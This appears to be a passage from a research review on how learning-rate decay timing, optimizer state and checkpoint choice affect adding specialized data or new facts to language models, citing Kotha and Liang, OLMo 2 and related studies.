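The learning rate when new data arrive can matter more than the data mixture. Kotha and Liang put the specialized data at the end of the run. For mathematics, lowering the rate over only the last tenth of training, instead of the whole run, helped about as much as using 28 times as much specialized data. With the longer decay, the rate was already close to zero when those data arrived.

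They think their continuous schedule beat separate pretraining and fine-tuning stages because it avoids raising the learning rate again and keeps the optimizer's running averages, which the separate stages reset. They therefore ask developers to release, along with the weights, the optimizer state from just before the learning rate decay. The experiment did not test these two factors separately, so it can't show how much each contributes.

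Some developers already start mid-training before the learning rate has fully decayed. OLMo 2 7B entered mid-training with the rate at about 19 percent of its peak, and Agaram 2.5B moved to its new data mix straight from the constant phase. Both examples involve finishing a new model, so they don't show which checkpoint a developer would choose for updating a model months after its release.

Most experiments on updating models don't compare checkpoints from different points in pretraining. Öncel et al., Palit et al., Kaplan et al. and Shi et al. started from finished models, and Wang et al. started from finished models or the end of their own pretraining runs. Liu et al. varied when new data entered during pretraining, and Kotha and Liang compared a continuous schedule with a restart after decay, but neither group tested recall of new facts.
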